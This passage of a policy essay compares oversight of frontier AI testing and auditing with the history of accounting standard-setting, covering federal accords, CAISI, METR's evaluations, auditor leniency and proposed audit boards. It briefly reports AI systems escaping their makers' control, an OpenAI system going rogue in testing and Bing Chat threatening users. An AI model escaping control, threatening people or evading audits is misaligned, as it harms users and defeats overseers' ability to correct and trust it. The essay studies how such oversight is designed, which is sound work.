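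The plan had opponents close to the President. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, blamed the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on America's "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. The administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that it had stalled. The argument about China may have contributed, though no public record explains the delay.

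### The September accord and the Warner bill

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the White House instead signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were following the accord.

Under self-policing, the developer picks the tests, pays for them, sees the results first and can stop the testing. This is faster and cheaper than an outside review, and it keeps dangerous details inside the company. But, as with capability thresholds, the developer decides what counts as a bad result even though a bad result would harm it.

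Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought to create an AI Safety Board by law. He tried to pass his bill without the usual Senate debate and vote, and Republicans blocked it the same day. A single objection is enough to stop a bill brought this way, so the defeat doesn't show how many senators opposed the board. A board created by statute would at least be harder to rename or abolish than an office created by a Commerce Secretary.

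House members had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing. The act would let federal authorities halt a model, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), which also mentioned a bipartisan bill on independent security audits. That bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act.

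Meanwhile, the White House became more involved with CAISI. After an order to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

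Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a centre close to the President might gain influence and money, which it badly needs. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more support. The former officials' account is anonymous and describes a request rather than a changed result, so there is no evidence yet that anyone has altered a finding. But outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did, because the centre's reports are suspended.

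### Outside auditors and private evaluators

States are relying more on private firms, such as the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. An auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework takes the company's thresholds as given, so a company that set its thresholds very high could get a clean report. The auditor might still catch a company that skipped a promised test, ran one with too few attempts or left out an unfavourable result.

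Developers who choose their own auditors can pick lenient ones. Suppose they can choose among three equally qualified firms, one of which accepts 20 extra successes in 100 as "not significant". That firm will win clients without any change to the standard, much as lenient rating agencies could before 2008. Registering verifiers, as California does, lets a state exclude incompetent or dishonest firms, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the register. In financial auditing, the PCAOB's inspections are supposed to catch auditors who are too easy on their clients. A state that wants the same protection will need inspectors who understand AI tests and can see the auditors' files.

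Private evaluators already test models before release. One of them, the research non-profit METR, designs its own tests and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Donors cover most of its costs, so a developer can't punish it by cancelling a contract. A developer can still refuse access to the next model or allow too little time for testing. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025, and warned that it had tested o3 only with simple supporting software. More effort to draw out the model's abilities might have produced higher scores.

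An evaluator may also have to give up some control over what it publishes to get access to confidential information. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received information that OpenAI does not normally share, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve the text. METR disclosed this condition in the report, but readers couldn't see what changes, if any, OpenAI had requested.

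The condition had a legitimate purpose, because OpenAI has trade secrets to protect and an evaluator that can't keep them confidential will learn less. A narrower right would serve that purpose nearly as well. For example, a developer could remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details but have no say over the conclusions, and the evaluator could publish the number of passages removed.

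## Theory and argument: independence, accountability and the limits of the comparison

People draw different lessons from the history of accounting standards. Some want to insulate standard-setters from politics, some want elected bodies to decide, and some think that formally independent boards end up serving industry. These lessons apply to AI only to the extent that AI testing resembles accounting.

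### Insulating the standard-setter

Lenders, investors, employees and regulators all use the same profit figure. Congress can help start-ups with a tax credit, and voters can see the cost. If it changes the definition of profit instead, the help does not appear in any budget, and everyone who uses profit for another purpose gets a worse figure.

Political pressure on an accounting rule can also hurt companies that did not lobby. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million before counting stock options, and one of them has granted options worth $30 million. That company lobbies successfully for a rule that leaves options out, so both report $100 million. If investors can't tell which company granted the options, they treat each as if it had earned the average, $85 million, which is $15 million less than the company without options earned.

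In a blog post quoted in Disclosure Hub's *The global business of accounting or your measurement my crisis* (2025), Armand Capisciolto, who chairs Canada's Accounting Standards Board, gave a practical reason to insulate accounting standards from politics. He argued that investors compare companies across borders, so they need standards that are "stable and reliable, regardless of political shifts". He admitted that global politics had made cooperation between countries harder that year.

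Insulation from political pressure helps a board most when the board already knows what it is trying to measure. Insulation could not help the FASB decide whether to value stock options when companies granted them or when they vested, because the board's own principles didn't settle the question.

### Leaving the choice to elected bodies

When a board decides how to count something, it also decides who gains and who loses. In the earlier example, the FASB's five unelected members voted on a 2009 change to write-downs that left a bank with $1.5 billion more regulatory capital. The change helped the bank's shareholders and left more risk with whoever might have to rescue the bank.

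*Regulatory Markets* applies this argument to AI. It calls many decisions in AI regulation "deeply value-laden choices", such as how much economic and political stability to risk for innovation. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear.

Elected governments can also delegate the work and keep the final say. When two critics claimed that the IASB lacked legitimacy and that politics had therefore returned to standard-setting, Danjou and Walton replied that the G20 leaders, the European Commission and the European Parliament all supported the board. They added that politics had always been part of standard-setting.

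But elected bodies may serve the public worst on questions that few voters follow. Waymire and Basu (2022), in *The Social Value of FASB*, interpret the research on Congress and accounting as showing that politicians' ideology matters most in debates about economic consequences, while special interests matter most in debates about technical details. They also cite a study suggesting that Congress and the SEC benefit from the FASB's independence because they can point to it when accused of favouring private interests. Politicians can then put pressure on a board without taking responsibility for the result.

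### Capture without threats

Karthik Ramanna, the accounting scholar who studied the backgrounds of FASB members with Abigail Allen, doubts that formal independence solves the problem. In *Political Standards*, he attributes changes in accounting rules to the private agendas of particular corporate interests, with help, sometimes unwitting, from business academics. He calls the setting a "thin political market" (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Karthik Ramanna on How a Quilt Of Special Interests Captured Corporate Accounting*), where a few companies know the subject well and have a lot at stake, while the public hardly notices it.

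Companies in this position supply the board's experts, the examples it works from and eventually its idea of good accounting, so they seldom need to threaten anyone. The word "quilt" also matters, because different interests can win on different rules even if no single group controls the board.

*Unreliable Accounts* (Ramanna, 2022) examines a change to the FASB's conceptual framework, the document that sets out the principles behind its standards. In 2010 the board replaced "reliability" as a fundamental property of good accounting with "faithful representation", meaning that a number should represent what it is said to represent. It also stopped treating "verifiability" as essential.

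The difference matters when a bank holds a bond that nobody is trading. An auditor can check an invoice showing that the bank paid 100, but two reasonable models might value the bond today at 70 and 90. That gap is a reason to keep reporting 100 if numbers must be verifiable, but the bank can report a model's estimate if they only have to represent today's value faithfully.

The FASB said people had misunderstood "reliability" to mean objective measurement, so the new term only clarified what the board had always intended. Ramanna checked this explanation against board minutes, staff documents and 27 interviews, including 13 with board members. According to his summary for ProMarket, a small group of senior FASB staff had long believed that people misread the word. But several board members and outside participants said the framework needed updating to fit fair value, which the FASB had been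 promoting for almost twenty years. One former member recalled that fair value was "the major thing hanging over our head".

Ramanna concludes that the evidence rules out neither explanation, but suspects that the board wanted protection from criticism. Rewriting the principles took years, and changing them to fit the standards they were supposed to guide was embarrassing. The boards also cast their final votes in January 2009, when fair value was under attack. Ramanna calls it "conceptual veiling" when regulators adopt a theory to justify a decision they have already made.

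The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the project began in 2004, well before the crisis. *A Study of the Replacement of "Reliability" by "Faithful Representation"*, a separate investigation by Pelger and Erb, found strong opposition to the change in the comment letters. Many of the letters linked the new term to fair value, so if the boards meant to hide their purpose, the attempt failed with many people. The study also found no significant rise in fair value accounting after the change. This fits better with the boards justifying existing rules than with them preparing for new ones.

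### The replies to Ramanna

Waymire and Basu agree with Ramanna about reliability but attribute the board's support for fair value to something closer to religious conviction than to industry control. The FASB kept extending fair value even after share prices fell in response to its earlier fair value standards. Haslam (2022) thinks the board was captured by the economics of financial markets, a way of thinking in which current market values serve investors best. On either account, a board could favour the finance industry without anyone lobbying it, and stricter rules on members' past jobs might not help much.

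The banks' campaign against fair value also suggests that the finance industry did not simply control the FASB. If it had, it would hardly have needed Congress to make the board relax its rules in 2009. Ramanna's patchwork of interests fits that fight better, but it is harder to disprove because almost any rule benefits somebody.

Morley, in *The pluralistic foundations of conceptual veiling*, questions how far Ramanna's account serves as a general causal explanation. Vogel (2022), in *The Politics of Accounting Standards*, finds the mixed motives revealing because standard interest-group models don't handle them well. A staff member can sincerely want to clarify a word while a colleague wants to defend fair value, and both can vote for the same text.

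Waymire and Basu also describe a weakness in the FASB's compulsory fee, which was meant to protect the board from companies but gave the SEC more influence over it. The law that freed the board from voluntary donations also gave the SEC power over the board's budget. In December 2006 the SEC refused to approve that budget, and by March 2007 it had gained the power to nominate and interview candidates for the board, though the trustees still make the appointments.

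Their most radical question is whether the FASB should keep its monopoly on American accounting standards. Competition might discipline a board that is too attached to one theory. But if companies could choose their standard-setter, they could look for the most lenient one, as bond sellers could with rating agencies. Criticism within the existing system has had some effect. According to Waymire and Basu, academic research prompted the IASB to restore caution, which it calls prudence, to its framework in 2018.

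### One AI decision, divided

A hypothetical AI threshold helps to show where each argument is strongest. Suppose that putting strict safeguards on a harmless model wastes $50 million, and releasing a dangerous one without them causes $5 billion of harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth their cost when

p × $5 billion > (1 − p) × $50 million

which is true once p passes about 1 per cent. If the harm is only $500 million, p has to pass about 9 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous would therefore need safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

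The 3 per cent is a factual estimate, and pressure can only make it less accurate, so the case for insulating it is strong. The harm figure depends partly on how much a society will spend to prevent deaths, which elected bodies should decide. But the developer holds most of the data behind the 3 per cent and employs many of the people who can interpret it, so a tester free of political pressure could still end up with the developer's estimate.

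### Where AI resembles accounting

Frontier AI has the features of a thin political market, and its small number of companies makes the problem worse. Suppose a looser definition would save an industry $1 billion. Split equally among 5,000 companies, that is $200,000 each, and most would leave the lobbying to others. Split among five AI developers, it is $200 million each, so any one of them would gain from lobbying even if the others did nothing. Few voters will follow an argument over how many attempts a hacking test allows, even if they care a great deal about AI.

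Private companies also hold much of the expertise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. It also cites research finding that most academic computer scientists had worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

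They worry that companies will delay regulation by demanding more evidence, as tobacco companies did. They point to a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, which didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. The ties don't make the article wrong, and it is reasonable to want evidence before passing a costly law. But companies control a lot of that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause.

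### Where it differs

Accounting has large, organised investors who lose money when companies misreport profits. Mutual funds and pension investors helped the FASB win the second fight over stock options. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have owned shares or used an AI model, and they can't organise in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

Insurers could partly fill this gap, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents wants honest tests. Some insurers currently exclude AI-related harm altogether, though Brundage and colleagues expect audits to provide the data insurers need to cover AI developers. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so neither the company nor its insurer has a financial reason to care about the whole loss.

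Accounting estimates can also be checked against outcomes, which may never be possible for AI estimates. When a bond matures, the bank learns how much it will be paid. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, ten years will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the figure is 99 per cent. A regulator would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which estimate was right. Cyberattacks are easier to learn from because smaller incidents happen more often.

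Accountants can draw on decades of agreed practice. An auditor deciding whether an error matters often starts from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of profit, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent for judging a change in a model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, while the IASB normally allows 120 days just for comments on a draft. Yet accounting still has unresolved problems, and Waymire and Basu complain that the FASB does not come close to measuring whether its standards' benefits exceed their costs.

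Secrecy may be the hardest difference to overcome. Published reasons and dissents let supporters of expensing stock options reopen the question after the FASB retreated. The classified tests under the June 2026 executive order leave no such public record. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected that secrecy makes an agency's decisions difficult to contest. A developer might learn enough to complain that a test was too strict, but outsiders would know too little to challenge a lenient one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also says that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency and one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

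The comparison with accounting is therefore better at predicting who will press for weaker AI definitions than at identifying who will resist.

### Tests that come before standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to treating AI evaluations as standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised body. In other technical fields, people agree on a standard and then test products against it, but in AI, they argue, the evaluation comes first and takes the standard's place.

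Companies can gain unearned authority by designing tests. A developer that designs a test for election misinformation looks like an expert on elections, though it may not have consulted anyone who runs them. Companies can also choose the benchmarks that suit them, because new ones appear constantly and there is no agreement on which to use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the centre of it.

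But Amodei's factual claim was reasonable, and Abdu and Jacobs themselves cite experts who think current benchmarks reveal little about safety in real use. It is also hard to write a good standard before anyone has tried to measure what it covers, and merchants kept accounts for centuries before anyone set accounting standards.

Their objection is stronger when a test result leads to a legal or commercial decision, because without an agreed limit the developer can choose one after seeing the score. Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come first, written with help from experts in the relevant harms and representatives of the public. They don't think this would remove politics, since companies have also used formal standards to raise rivals' costs.

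### Gadinis's standards board

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who admires the design of the IASB, wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers and wants auditors to check that they follow it. The idea of borrowing such boards predates the current debate and appears in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). Gadinis's case for an independent board rests partly on *Trump v. Slaughter*, after which the President could dismiss the head of an AI agency at will. An article in Lawfare likewise concludes that the ruling took the independent federal agency "off the table".

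Gadinis thinks companies have already built much of what a regulator would need. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But no independent outsider verifies that such reviews take place as described. California has begun registering people who could do this, and Gadinis asks what standard they will use.

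A full-time board with its own foundation would avoid the failure of the Accounting Principles Board, whose members voted on rules that affected their firms' clients. A rival plan, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, would come close to repeating that failure, because each developer would have a seat on the governing board and staff on loan from the developers could help write the audit rules. The paper argues that companies already lobby in private, so a formal process would at least be visible. That is true, but the plan would also let companies vote on the board's decisions instead of having to persuade it from outside.

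Gadinis's plan could repeat an older mistake. The first American accounting committee often let companies choose among the methods they already used. A board that starts from developers' existing procedures might likewise write a standard that all of them already meet. Auditors could then confirm that a company held every review it had promised, even if the reviewers had approved every dangerous model.

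The plan also depends on a public authority. The SEC controlled access to American markets, so it could insist on reforming the international accounting committee. If the President now controls every agency that could do the same for AI, the agency that forces developers to accept the board could also force the board to weaken its standard.

Giving a private body its own power to punish companies creates a different problem. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raised constitutional objections to an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, whose rules would bind members with the force of law. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes avoiding this problem by having accredited private organisations only measure and assess, while the government keeps all binding decisions. A President would find it harder to control the organisations' findings, but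 could still ignore them.

### Separating specification, infrastructure and evaluation

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, responds to the plans from Demis Hassabis and the Treasury for a body like FINRA. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised NIST on AI. All three authors would divide the work among separately funded institutions.

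| Function | Who would pay or do the work |
|---|---|
| Specifications: what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only neutral funders, with no money from AI companies |
| Infrastructure: shared testing tools | AI companies, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluation: running the tests | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND for national security and CDT for civil rights |

This would avoid the failure of the credit-rating agencies, since a developer could not hire a more lenient evaluator. It would also remove the kind of funding threat that the FASB reportedly faced in 1993. Developers would sign multi-year agreements linking their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so they could not quietly withdraw either. They could still bargain over the terms when an agreement expired.

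The ban on industry money for specifications goes further than accounting ever did. It may go too far, since the FASB resisted pressure from companies in 2004 while funded by their compulsory fees. Without industry money, funding would have to come from donors, who can change their minds, or from a government, which can cut the budget, as the SEC cut the PCAOB's. A compulsory fee on developers might be safer than either if neither the developers nor a single official could reduce it.

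Developers could also gain influence through the testing tools. In Gringras's experiment, the same scaffold lowered one company's safety score and raised another's, so whoever sets the defaults in shared software could alter a result without changing the specification. Evaluators would need the right to modify the tools and publish their changes.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of secrecy. They note that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas AI tests soon will. They propose publishing ratings, giving developers confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. The public would know when a model had done badly, but would still have to trust that the rating matched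 the classified details.

They also want the new body to admit that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. That partly answers Abdu and Jacobs's objection, because the specification would come before the verdict and the body would have to revise the specification as testing improved.

### Four levels of audit

The January 2026 framework by Brundage and colleagues focuses on how much an audit can establish and defines four levels of assurance. The costs it gives are their own very uncertain estimates.

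| Level | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited testing and the company's own statements | Gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 per audit |
| 2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more per audit |
| 3 | Access to all company activities, with monitoring over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
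| 4 | Checks designed to withstand well-funded cheating | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. The leading developers should soon reach the second. The third is very difficult today, and the fourth appears impossible. Second-level audits of five developers might cost about $5 million, half of CAISI's yearly budget, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

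Labelling the levels could prevent a misunderstanding common in financial auditing, where readers may take a clean report as proof that nobody committed fraud. A first-level report would make clear that the auditor had largely taken the company's word. Auditors could also choose their own measures instead of the company's, and would draw negative conclusions if the company withheld information without good reason.

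The framework tries to prevent lenient auditing through standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. But it doesn't require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit until the third level. At the lower levels, which are the ones feasible now, it could repeat the rating agencies' conflict of interest. The small number of developers adds to the problem by making auditors more dependent on each client. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses 0.2 per cent of its revenue when one leaves, while an AI auditor with five loses 20 per cent. Second-level auditors are supposed to draw their income from varied sources, but they would have to find much of it outside frontier AI. Some of the framework's many contributors also work for organisations that could sell such audits.

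To oversee the auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. This would catch some auditors who were too lenient with their clients, but it would also give the government the kind of control that the SEC used over the PCAOB in 2025 and 2026. An administration that wanted lighter AI audits could begin by refusing to approve stricter standards. Brundage and colleagues also propose one safeguard that doesn't depend on the government. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, so outsiders might notice if the audits became weaker.
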